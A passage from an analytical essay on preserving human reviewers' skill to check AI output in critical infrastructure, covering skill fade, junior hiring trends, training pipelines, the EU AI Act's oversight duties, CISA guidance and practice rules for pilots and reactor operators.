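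With the same 10% loss and four-period delay, the reserve rule further raises what the organisation would have to start with, to 11.4 (8.31 × 1.372). At that level, its reviewers would catch about 96% of errors when the checker failed and still catch 90% three periods later. If they started at exactly 90%, they would catch only about 81% by then.

The organisation can use the same documents to measure how well reviewers use the checker, by testing the reviewers alone, the checker alone and the two together. If each adds separate evidence, the squared d-prime of the combination should equal the sum of the squared d-primes of the other two. A lower result means that the reviewers and the checker rely on some of the same evidence, or that the reviewers aren't making full use of the checker, perhaps because they defer to it. If the checker reports only pass or fail, the lack of detail may explain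 part of the shortfall. Testing the checker again on current work can also reveal that it has become less accurate.

An organisation can estimate how fast skill fades by repeating the unaided test later and recording how much practice and training people had in between, but this takes a lot of data. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the squared d-prime has a standard error of about 0.8. That is small enough to distinguish 2.71 from the 8.56 needed for the 90% target, but too large to detect the loss of 0.37 that the simulated organisation would have in one period without training.

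For document work, a test of this size would take 4,000 hours (200 documents at 20 hours each), more than half the yearly capacity of the office with five reviewers. A plant could use short extracts instead and combine results from several reviewers, but it would then learn less about errors that only show up when someone compares distant parts of a long document.

Seeded errors also test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that someone thought to insert. A reviewer may be good at finding wrong valve numbers but poor at noticing a missing hazard. The test cases should resemble the work reviewers would face during an interruption. If the checker fails because a plant has installed unfamiliar equipment, a test on familiar equipment will make the reviewers look better prepared than they are.

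### Where the model could be wrong

The model's main result depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill, which it often isn't. Suppose an AI tool lists every assumption in a hazard analysis. An expert could quickly see which assumption is false for the plant in question, while a novice could do little with the list. Improving such a tool would make expertise more valuable, so a sensible organisation might invest more in expertise. Even within the model, the result can reverse when the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates only a false-alarm rate below about 2.3%. It holds again once the checker, using only the basic evidence, catches at least half of all errors.

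The model also excludes common-mode errors, so it overstates the detection rate if people and the checker both rely on the same wrong drawing.

It is also unclear how quickly people lose skill. In the simulation, organisations lose 15% of their skill per period if they don't renew it. Neither the colonoscopy nor the pilot studies estimate this rate, and the Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that some skills may fade slowly, at least when people keep up part of their practice. If so, the best checker would leave a much smaller gap. Gan and Gan acknowledge that no study has isolated the chain from better checking to less practice to weaker skill.

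They propose a trial that could test whether reviewers lose skill when they use an AI checker. An organisation would give the checker to its teams in random order and test every team without it, both before and after the team received it. Results from teams still waiting for the checker would show whether other changes at the organisation had affected everyone. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training to see whether it prevented a decline. The Polish study could not distinguish a loss of skill from a change in effort or patients, and this design could do much better.

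Real organisations also don't plan as carefully as the one in the model. Many have probably never measured their reviewers' unaided skill and don't know how fast it fades. They might keep too little skill without realising it, or more than the model predicts because a regulator requires practice or experts enjoy doing some work by hand.

The model only covers failures that people know about. If the checker stops catching a certain kind of error and nobody notices, nobody will start checking by hand, and even a large reserve of skill won't help. The model also leaves out automation bias. Its simulated reviewers fully use their own judgement while the checker works, which real reviewers often don't do, so the 99.3% detection rate may be too high.

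### When no reserve is needed

An organisation may need few or no skilled reviewers in reserve if other evidence is good enough. It needs none if a second, independent checker still meets the detection target when the first fails. For example, a plant that relies on a proof checker could keep a separately written one ready. This works only if the same fault can't disable both, so two AI checkers that run on the same cloud service would not be independent enough.

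An engineering office can also wait. If its checker is down for two weeks, it can usually postpone a change to a valve procedure. The office doesn't need staff who can do the checking themselves if the interruption is certain to end before the next important decision, or if outside experts can arrive in time. But interruptions can last much longer. The Idaho safety-analysis tool ran on an AI model that the government's cloud service was about to retire, and a plant that built its checking around such a model might have to wait for a replacement to be approved.

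An organisation can also suspend or reduce the service that depends on the checks. Operators can shut down a reactor, and air traffic supervisors can accept fewer flights. These measures prevent some errors from causing harm, but they can leave people without power or transport, so an organisation shouldn't rely on them for months.

A less drastic choice is to accept more false alarms during the interruption. In the simulation, increasing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises detection at the organisation with the best checker from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill. It also roughly halves the capacity needed to catch 90% of errors, from 8.31 to 4.26. But reviewers also send back 200 of every 1,000 correct documents instead of 50, which is tolerable for routine paperwork but not for urgent repairs.

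Power grid operators have the fewest of these options. They can't pause the grid while a supplier repairs the checker, and they may have only minutes to act when a line is overloaded. Rejecting a recommendation because it looks doubtful can be as dangerous as following it. Unless they have a second way to test an action, such as a separate simulator, they need people who already have the skill to judge it when the checker fails.

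## What happens if fewer junior staff learn the work?

Experienced reviewers eventually leave, and an organisation needs people who have learned the work to replace them. AI could reduce the supply of these people in three ways. Employers may hire fewer juniors. Juniors may learn less because AI does the tasks they used to learn from. Senior staff may be too busy checking AI output to teach them.

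Hiring too few juniors and failing to teach those hired are problems that need different remedies. A better training programme doesn't help a company that hires no juniors, and hiring twice as many helps little if nobody has time to teach them. Employment statistics show only the lack of hiring, because a graduate who spends three years pasting AI drafts into a template still counts as an employed junior engineer.

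### Learning a programming library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less from a task when AI helps them with it. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution to both tasks.

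Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had to find errors in code, work out what code does and answer questions about the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a statistically significant difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The paper gives the gap as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

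The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, which of these skills is the closest to a reviewer's job. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant.

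| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and wrote and fixed the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
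| Began with a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find errors or confirm the code was right | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who like to understand things may have scored well for that reason. Still, the people with the highest scores let AI write their code, as did those who scored 39%, and differed mainly in asking about the code afterwards. The people with the lowest scores used the assistant to check their code. A junior engineer who keeps sending a draft back to an AI tool until it finds nothing wrong may similarly learn very little about errors.

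The experiment took about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The results therefore show how people who can already program learn a new tool, which is much easier than training a graduate to review a safety analysis as an engineer. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which do more of the work unprompted.

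In their first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, even after a warning. An employer that wants trainees to do some work without AI will have to check that they do.

Results from other trials are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished text or solutions.

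Junior staff don't have to learn less when they use AI, but they probably will if they use it in the quickest way. Shen and Tamkin told their participants to finish as fast as they could, and many junior engineers work under similar instructions.

### Who has time to teach?

Reviewers who teach trainees have less time to check documents. In the earlier example, a full check takes 20 hours and an office with five reviewers can check up to 375 documents a year. If the office has four trainees and each needs 200 hours of a reviewer's time a year, the reviewers can check 40 fewer documents. When AI triples the number of drafts, those 800 hours of teaching are easy to cut, because nobody will notice the effect for years.

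Something like this may have happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Each reviewer there had about twice as many code changes to review, and written human comments became much rarer. Juniors learn a lot from such comments, but the researchers measured how the company reviewed its code, not what its juniors learned.

AI can also do some of the teaching. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people asked the assistant for explanations more often than for code (79 requests compared with 51). If an AI assistant explains what a relief valve does, the senior engineer has more time to explain why a particular plant has two of them, but still has to spend that time with the trainee instead of on more checking.

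### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

In the United States, young people have lost ground in jobs where AI can do most of the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

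From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore employ about 19% fewer young people than if they had grown at the same rate as the others (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). In data up to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. One would expect this pattern if AI were taking over beginners' work.

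Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause. Some of the differences between occupations more and less exposed to AI began before ChatGPT's release, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys.

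Remote work is the main rival explanation, because many jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler analyzed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. When they separated the two causes, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using data from the same two researchers, and their gap persisted.

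Dobson (2026) says in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. If this is because beginners are harder to teach remotely, bringing teams back into the same building would help more than restricting AI. Remote work should matter little in control rooms, where people work side by side, but it could matter in the design offices that check drawings and safety documents.

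In France, the evidence concerns people joining and leaving jobs. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study from October 2026, found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29, comparing March 2026 with November 2022:

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
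|---|---|---|
| New permanent contracts | 28% lower | 7.5% lower |
| Permanent contracts that ended | 23% lower | 6% lower |

This amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. But young people already in these jobs are leaving them less often, so those who are hired have longer to learn. Firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

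Canadian researchers are more doubtful about AI's role. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline, which also occurred in jobs with little exposure to AI. CSLS's *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada’s Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026) found that the weakness in hiring was concentrated among teenagers, few of whom would be training as engineers.

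The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have more trouble getting work in occupations exposed to AI. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, with almost no difference in how often people lost or left their jobs. The bank's researchers cautioned that AI may not be the only cause.

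The Nordic studies disagree too. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) describes a study that used three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers particularly vulnerable in Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI in 2025. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people in Sweden are losing ground in AI-related fields while older workers gain, but it attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

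It therefore seems clear that young people in several countries are finding it harder to enter some occupations exposed to AI, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. None of these studies focuses on people who will one day check a reactor's safety analysis or a grid operator's switching plan. The most exposed occupations in the French study include translators, journalists and financial analysts. The closest match is software work, since much critical infrastructure depends on software. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that hiring for coding-intensive jobs has fallen sharply in Canada.

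### Why infrastructure was already short of staff

Critical infrastructure had trouble finding skilled people long before language models, and older causes explain most of it.

US air traffic control is a good example. Controllers generally have to retire at 56, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally can't hire beginners who are 31 or older. New controllers usually need two to three years to qualify fully. In August 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 controllers for striking, then hired large numbers of replacements within a few years. Many of those replacements reached retirement at about the same time, a generation later. Budget cuts interrupted hiring in 2013, and the pandemic closed the training academy for several months in 2020. AI didn't cause these problems. In January 2026, a review by Carvell and colleagues found that controllers still had few tools that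 recommended actions.

Only one new nuclear power reactor started up in the United States between 1997 and 2022, so for a generation nuclear plants hired mainly to replace people who left. Operators typically train for 18 months to two years to get their licence, and many have worked elsewhere in the plant first. Most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's recent staff losses were voluntary retirements.

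A shortage of engineers was part of the reason for the nuclear industry's virtual assistant, so AI there has so far been more a response to the shortage than a cause of it. But AI could prolong the shortage, because a plant that can't find enough engineers and buys an AI tool to do some of their work has less reason to train new ones.

### What a pause in hiring does to 40 reviewers

The effect of a pause in hiring depends mostly on how long training takes. Suppose a grid company has 40 reviewers. Each works for ten years after qualifying, so 4 leave every year, and 4 newly qualified reviewers replace them. Training takes six years, so 24 people are in training at any time. The company then buys an AI tool that does the trainees' routine work. It takes on a group of trainees in year 0 and no more until year 8.

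The table shows what happens if the company then returns to its old intake of 4 a year, or doubles it to 8.

| End of year | Trainees, at 4 a year | Reviewers, at 4 a year | Trainees, at 8 a year | Reviewers, at 8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 12 | 40 | 12 | 40 |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| 13 | 24 | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| 16 | 24 | 12 | 48 | 24 |
| 18 | 24 | 20 | 48 | 40 |

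For six years, the company still has 40 reviewers. It spends less on trainees, and its reviewers have more time to check documents because they teach fewer people, so its results may even improve. The only warning sign is the falling number of trainees.

By the end of year 8, the company has 32 reviewers and has started hiring again. But the new trainees don't qualify until year 14, so the number of reviewers keeps falling and reaches 12 at the end of year 13. If the company takes on 4 trainees a year, as it did before, it doesn't get back to 40 reviewers until year 23.

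Doubling the intake brings the company back to 40 reviewers in year 18, if the existing reviewers can teach that many people. Before the pause, the company had 0.6 trainees per reviewer. At the end of year 13, it has 4 per reviewer, and its 12 reviewers also have to do the checking that 40 people used to do. The large groups cause trouble again later, because the 40 people who qualify in years 14 to 18 will all leave in years 24 to 28, much as the controllers hired after the 1981 strike left close together.

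The company could reduce the fall by persuading people to retire later. If everyone due to leave from year 7 onwards stayed two more years, the number would fall only to 20. The company could also recruit reviewers from other companies, but only if those companies had continued to train them. A reviewer from another grid would also have to learn this company's grid first.

Gan and Gan's reserve rule deals with the same kind of delay. Here the delay lasts six years, and the company used up most of its margin before anyone saw a shortage.

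### The Missing Junior Loop

In the cohort example, the company could have avoided its mistake by counting its trainees. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies may stop training people even if they understand the consequences.

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI creates a "Missing Junior Loop". Juniors become experts by doing routine work, such as checking that a valve list matches a drawing, which gradually gives them the experience to judge cases that no rule covers. AI can do the routine work more cheaply, so companies hire fewer juniors, and some years later fewer people have that experience. Meanwhile, AI produces more output that needs an expert's judgement.

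They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior experts write down what they know and the company uses it to train the AI that replaces them. But when an engineer who has looked after the same pumps for 30 years retires, the plant is better off if some of that knowledge is on record. The danger is that managers may treat the record as a full replacement for the engineer's expertise.

A company may stop training because it pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose training a reviewer costs $600,000 in pay and teaching over six years, and the trainee does routine work worth $450,000 in that time, leaving a net cost of $150,000. Once qualified, the reviewer is worth $400,000 more than their pay to whichever company employs them. If the reviewer has an even chance of leaving for a competitor as soon as they qualify, the company that trained them can expect a gain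 of $200,000, which still exceeds the net cost of training.

Now suppose AI can do much of the same routine work, so the trainee's contribution is worth only $250,000. The net cost rises to $350,000, more than the $200,000 the company can expect to get back. The company stops training reviewers, even though the industry as a whole would still gain $50,000 from each new one. If every company does the same, none can hire reviewers from the others.

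These numbers are hypothetical, but they show which facts matter. The argument is strongest for engineers whose skills are useful to many employers. It is weaker for US reactor operators, whose licences apply to particular plants, and for air traffic controllers, most of whom have only one possible employer in the country. Trainees could also accept lower pay or agree to repay part of the training cost if they leave, as some pilots do.

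Catalini and colleagues present a theory and do not measure how much expertise people gain from routine work. Some of that work probably teaches very little. An engineer who has compared 500 valve lists with 500 drawings may have learned most of what they could from the first 50, so AI could take over the other 450 without much loss. But usually nobody knows which 50 a trainee needs.

### Could people learn faster, or could fewer be enough?

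Catalini and colleagues expect AI to help replace the lost practice. A simulator can give a trainee controller a year's worth of unusual situations in a few weeks. An AI tool could do the same for document review by producing hundreds of procedures with known errors and immediately showing trainees which errors they missed, something a junior engineer may never find out in ordinary work.

If the people the grid company hires from year 8 onwards needed three years of training instead of six, the number of reviewers would fall only to 24 instead of 12. But a simulator teaches only what someone has built into it. It may not teach a piping engineer that fitters can't reach a certain valve without scaffolding, which people usually learn by watching fitters try. Trainees also need to find errors themselves during practice, since Shen and Tamkin's participants learned least when the assistant found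 the errors for them.

The company may also need fewer reviewers, because automated checkers can take over much of the work. Suppose it needed only 20. With six years of training and an intake of 4 a year, it would be short of reviewers from year 12 to year 17, instead of from year 7 to year 22. If training also took only three years, it would always have at least 24 reviewers, enough to avoid a shortage.

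These two changes may not happen together, though. The checks left to people would be the hardest ones, such as whether an analysis has missed a hazard or whether a model matches the real plant, and these could take longer to learn than the routine checks. With only 20 reviewers, each departure would also matter more, and the person leaving could be the only one who knows a particular substation.

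Licensed occupations have some protection because their employers can't stop training. US rules, for example, require a minimum number of licensed operators at a reactor, and an AI tool that halves the work in the control room doesn't change that number unless the regulator agrees. But many of the engineers who check designs, procedures and safety analyses need no personal licence, and AI is already drafting these documents. Licensed operators can also be affected indirectly, since many reactor operators first work as equipment operators. If a plant automates equipment operators' rounds, its future reactor operators will start with less knowledge of the equipment.

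To find out who is right, organisations would have to measure how long people take to become competent. An employer could randomly assign new engineers to learn with AI practice or in the usual way, then test both groups every year, without AI, on the same kinds of documents with planted errors. Multiple-choice tests or a supervisor's impression would not be enough. If the AI group reached the standard of a qualified reviewer in three years instead of six, the missing routine work would matter much less.

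The number of reviewers needed is harder to establish. Employers would have to record how many hours experts spend on each document or decision after the automated checks, including the difficult cases, and how many people they would need if the automated checkers failed. They would also have to publish their number of trainees per reviewer. National employment data can't supply this figure because they group the few hundred people who can check a grid's protection settings with all other engineers.

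## Which rules and practices keep people able to check?

An organisation that runs infrastructure can save money by letting its reviewers' skill decline, while other people may bear much of the harm from a missed error. Lawmakers can respond by requiring competent reviewers or a minimum amount of practice. The European Union's AI law requires competence, while US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots also require recent practice.

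### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act gives duties to the provider, which develops an AI system, and to the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output. They must also be able to reject or reverse the output, stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias.

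The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, such as a grid company, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together, the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, especially access to the facts and the power to intervene. They are vaguer about tired reviewers and bad incentives, unless "support" covers these problems.

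Neither article sets a detection rate or a minimum amount of practice. The full text in activeMind.legal's *Article 26* also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person would notice a wrong valve position.

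The duty on automation bias is probably the weakest, because people often defer to a system even when they know it is imperfect. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but only the grid company can reduce the number of recommendations an operator has to check each shift.

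*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened a more general duty to train staff. Article 4 of the AI Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now support the development of this knowledge but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The Act's one concrete rule about checking requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before a deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. It has no such rule for power or water.

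### Which infrastructure uses are high-risk?

Few of the AI tools now in use in infrastructure are likely to count as high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). An infrastructure system must meet three conditions:

- The provider intends it to be a safety component.
- It helps to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
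- A national government has designated its deployer as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

The same software can therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The draft guidelines also distinguish systems that directly protect people or equipment from those that only inform, support or optimise.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |
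| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic without directly triggering any change |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasting demand, where other systems handle safety |

A tool like GridOptions, which recommends actions to grid operators, falls between the two electricity examples. Whether it counts as a safety component may depend on what happens when it fails. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can be a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The 2026 amendment kept both criteria, but its introduction excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or better performance.

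The rules would probably not cover a European plant's use of AI to draft valve procedures, since the software only supplies text. A lawyer could argue that a wrong safety limit in that text endangers people, but the draft guidelines give little support for this. Articles 14 and 26 would then offer no protection for much of the document checking that takes the most expertise.

Aircraft and trains come under separate product laws, and the two articles don't apply to them directly. The European Commission must take the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. Those requirements don't include the deployer's duty to assign competent people.

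### When do the duties begin?

Infrastructure operators do not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure uses in the table, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company could therefore buy a tool in November 2027 and remain outside the rules for years. Suppliers rarely leave AI software unchanged for long, so how long the exemption lasts depends on which updates count as significant.

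McClune (2026) complains in a November opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody has explained how companies should meet the oversight duty or how anyone will enforce it. The 2026 amendment does require the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26. Those guidelines would be a good place to say that deployers should test whether their reviewers can find errors.

### What CISA advises about manual skills

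The most specific official advice about infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in six other countries. It deals with the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers.

The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses. If an AI tool reports that a pump is healthy, for example, a technician can touch the casing or listen to the bearings. Checking against other evidence is a good way to catch common-mode errors, provided the AI doesn't use the same readings.

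They also advise operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before they return to conventional automation or manual control. They say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, and that AI should have only limited control of equipment without a human in the loop.

CISA and its partners list maintaining human training as a benefit of human oversight, but oversight does this only if the work gives people practice. An operator who approves 50 correct recommendations in a shift may get no practice at working out what to do without a recommendation.

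The guidance is voluntary and does not specify how often staff should work without AI. A water company could follow it by sending operators on a one-day course every few years. The agencies may have had good reason not to set a frequency, because the right amount of practice for a small pumping station would be far too little for a national grid.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms, which suggested that people usually can't do the oversight the policies expect. Green concluded that the policies give faulty systems undeserved legitimacy, because officials can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying a person makes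 the final decision.

Suppose a water company wants an AI to set chlorine doses, and the regulator worries that the AI will make errors. The company promises that an operator will approve every change, and the regulator agrees. But the operator receives 200 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, or one every three to four minutes, while also running the plant. The promise may have secured the regulator's approval, and it also lets the company blame the operator if something goes wrong.

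Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Much of Green's evidence comes from decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where a judge has no instrument for checking what the defendant will do. Engineers can often check a recommendation against a simulation or a source document, so this evidence applies less directly to them. It is still relevant, because the experiments with pilots and doctors show that people also accept wrong advice when they have good evidence in front of them.

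Another reply is that weak oversight can be better than none, since a reviewer who catches 40% of dangerous errors still prevents some accidents. This is a good reason to keep a reviewer once a system is in use, but it doesn't address Green's worry that the system should have been rejected and was approved because it had a reviewer.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a system that nobody can oversee would break the law. This would largely answer Green if regulators tested whether oversight worked. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override a system, rather than just a reviewer's presence.

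Green's proposal and the AI Act are compatible. A regulator could ask the water company to plant errors among the 200 recommendations during a trial, and approve the AI only if operators caught enough of them. If they missed too many, the company would have to reduce the operators' workload, add an automated checker or give up the plan.

### Rules that count practice

A practice floor is a rule requiring people to do a minimum amount of a task by hand to stay qualified. Rules for reactor operators and airline pilots come close to this, although neither set of rules was designed with AI in mind.

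A licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete at least 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator's direction before working alone again. Operators also take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

A US airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Pilots who have not done so must requalify, which they can do in a simulator.

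An inspector can check compliance with these rules by reading a log, and an employer can't cut practice to save money. An inspector would find it much harder to show that an engineer with a degree and 20 years of experience lacks "the necessary competence".

However, such a rule can maintain the wrong skill. Three landings every 90 days give pilots practice at handling the aircraft, but little practice at the mental tasks that caused more trouble for the pilots Casner and colleagues tested.

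The reactor rule has a similar gap, because it counts shifts regardless of what the operator does during them. If an AI assistant someday diagnoses every fault, an operator could meet the requirement each quarter without diagnosing any. The yearly test would probably reveal this, as long as the operator had to take it without the assistant. So a practice requirement works best together with a test, because the requirement keeps people doing the work and the test shows whether that was enough.

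A practice floor could require engineers who check documents to do a certain number of complete hazard reviews without AI each year. Counting the documents they approve would be useless. Nobody knows the right number of reviews, which would have to depend on how quickly skill fades and how long new training takes.

### The FAA's advice on flying by hand

The airline industry shows that a regulator may learn little from issuing voluntary advice. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert called *Manual Flight Operations*. The agency had analyzed flight data and found an increase in manual handling errors, and it warned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, such as when the workload was low.

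Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA also hadn't made sure that airlines' training focused enough on manual flying. The advice may have worked well at some airlines and had no effect at others, but the FAA could not tell which.

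Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in several hand-flown manoeuvres, including recovery from a stall, so the audit no longer describes the whole system. But the World Economic Forum article overstates the requirement when it says that pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot" and offers this as a model for other workers. Pilots normally fly takeoffs and most landings by hand, but practising hand flying during the rest of the flight was only recommended.

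CISA's guidance could have the same problem. A regulator could avoid it by asking plants to report how many hours each reviewer worked without AI, since AI systems usually record those hours already.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Rules can require practice and competence, but employers still have to organise the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) collects many ways to do this. Its proposals concern AI agents, but most also suit checking documents. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new trials.

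Like Stein, they propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This has better experimental support than most of their other proposals. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, these people followed wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so employers who choose tools by user preference may choose the wrong ones.

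In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022, *Who Goes First?*) found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

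Judging first therefore seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The practice is useful when accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one. A plant could require it for safety limits and hazard lists, and skip it for routine paperwork.

Before reading a 208-page safety analysis, a specialist could spend two hours listing the hazards, protective systems and approximate limits they expect to find. The list would make them more likely to notice if the draft never mentions the reactor protection system.

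### Drills in which the AI is wrong

Simulator drills can teach people to check more. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training later looked at more of the evidence before accepting its advice, though their checking was still incomplete. Stein describes similar results for pilots.

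This evidence reflects control-room conditions better than most, but 24 people in a laboratory is a small sample, and nobody in these studies used a modern language model. Such a model can give a detailed and convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis, which might be harder to resist than a wrong message from an older system.

A good drill should include wrong answers from the AI as well as outages. An operator notices a blank screen immediately and can switch to manual control. But if the AI confidently attributes low flow to a pump when the cause is a closed valve, the operator has to find the mistake without any warning that there is one. Instructors also shouldn't announce which scenarios contain a wrong answer, because operators would then be more suspicious than on an ordinary day.

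Reactor operators already train in simulators, so adding AI failures to that training would be fairly easy. To train engineers who check documents, someone would first have to build a collection of faulty drafts.

### Scheduled work without AI

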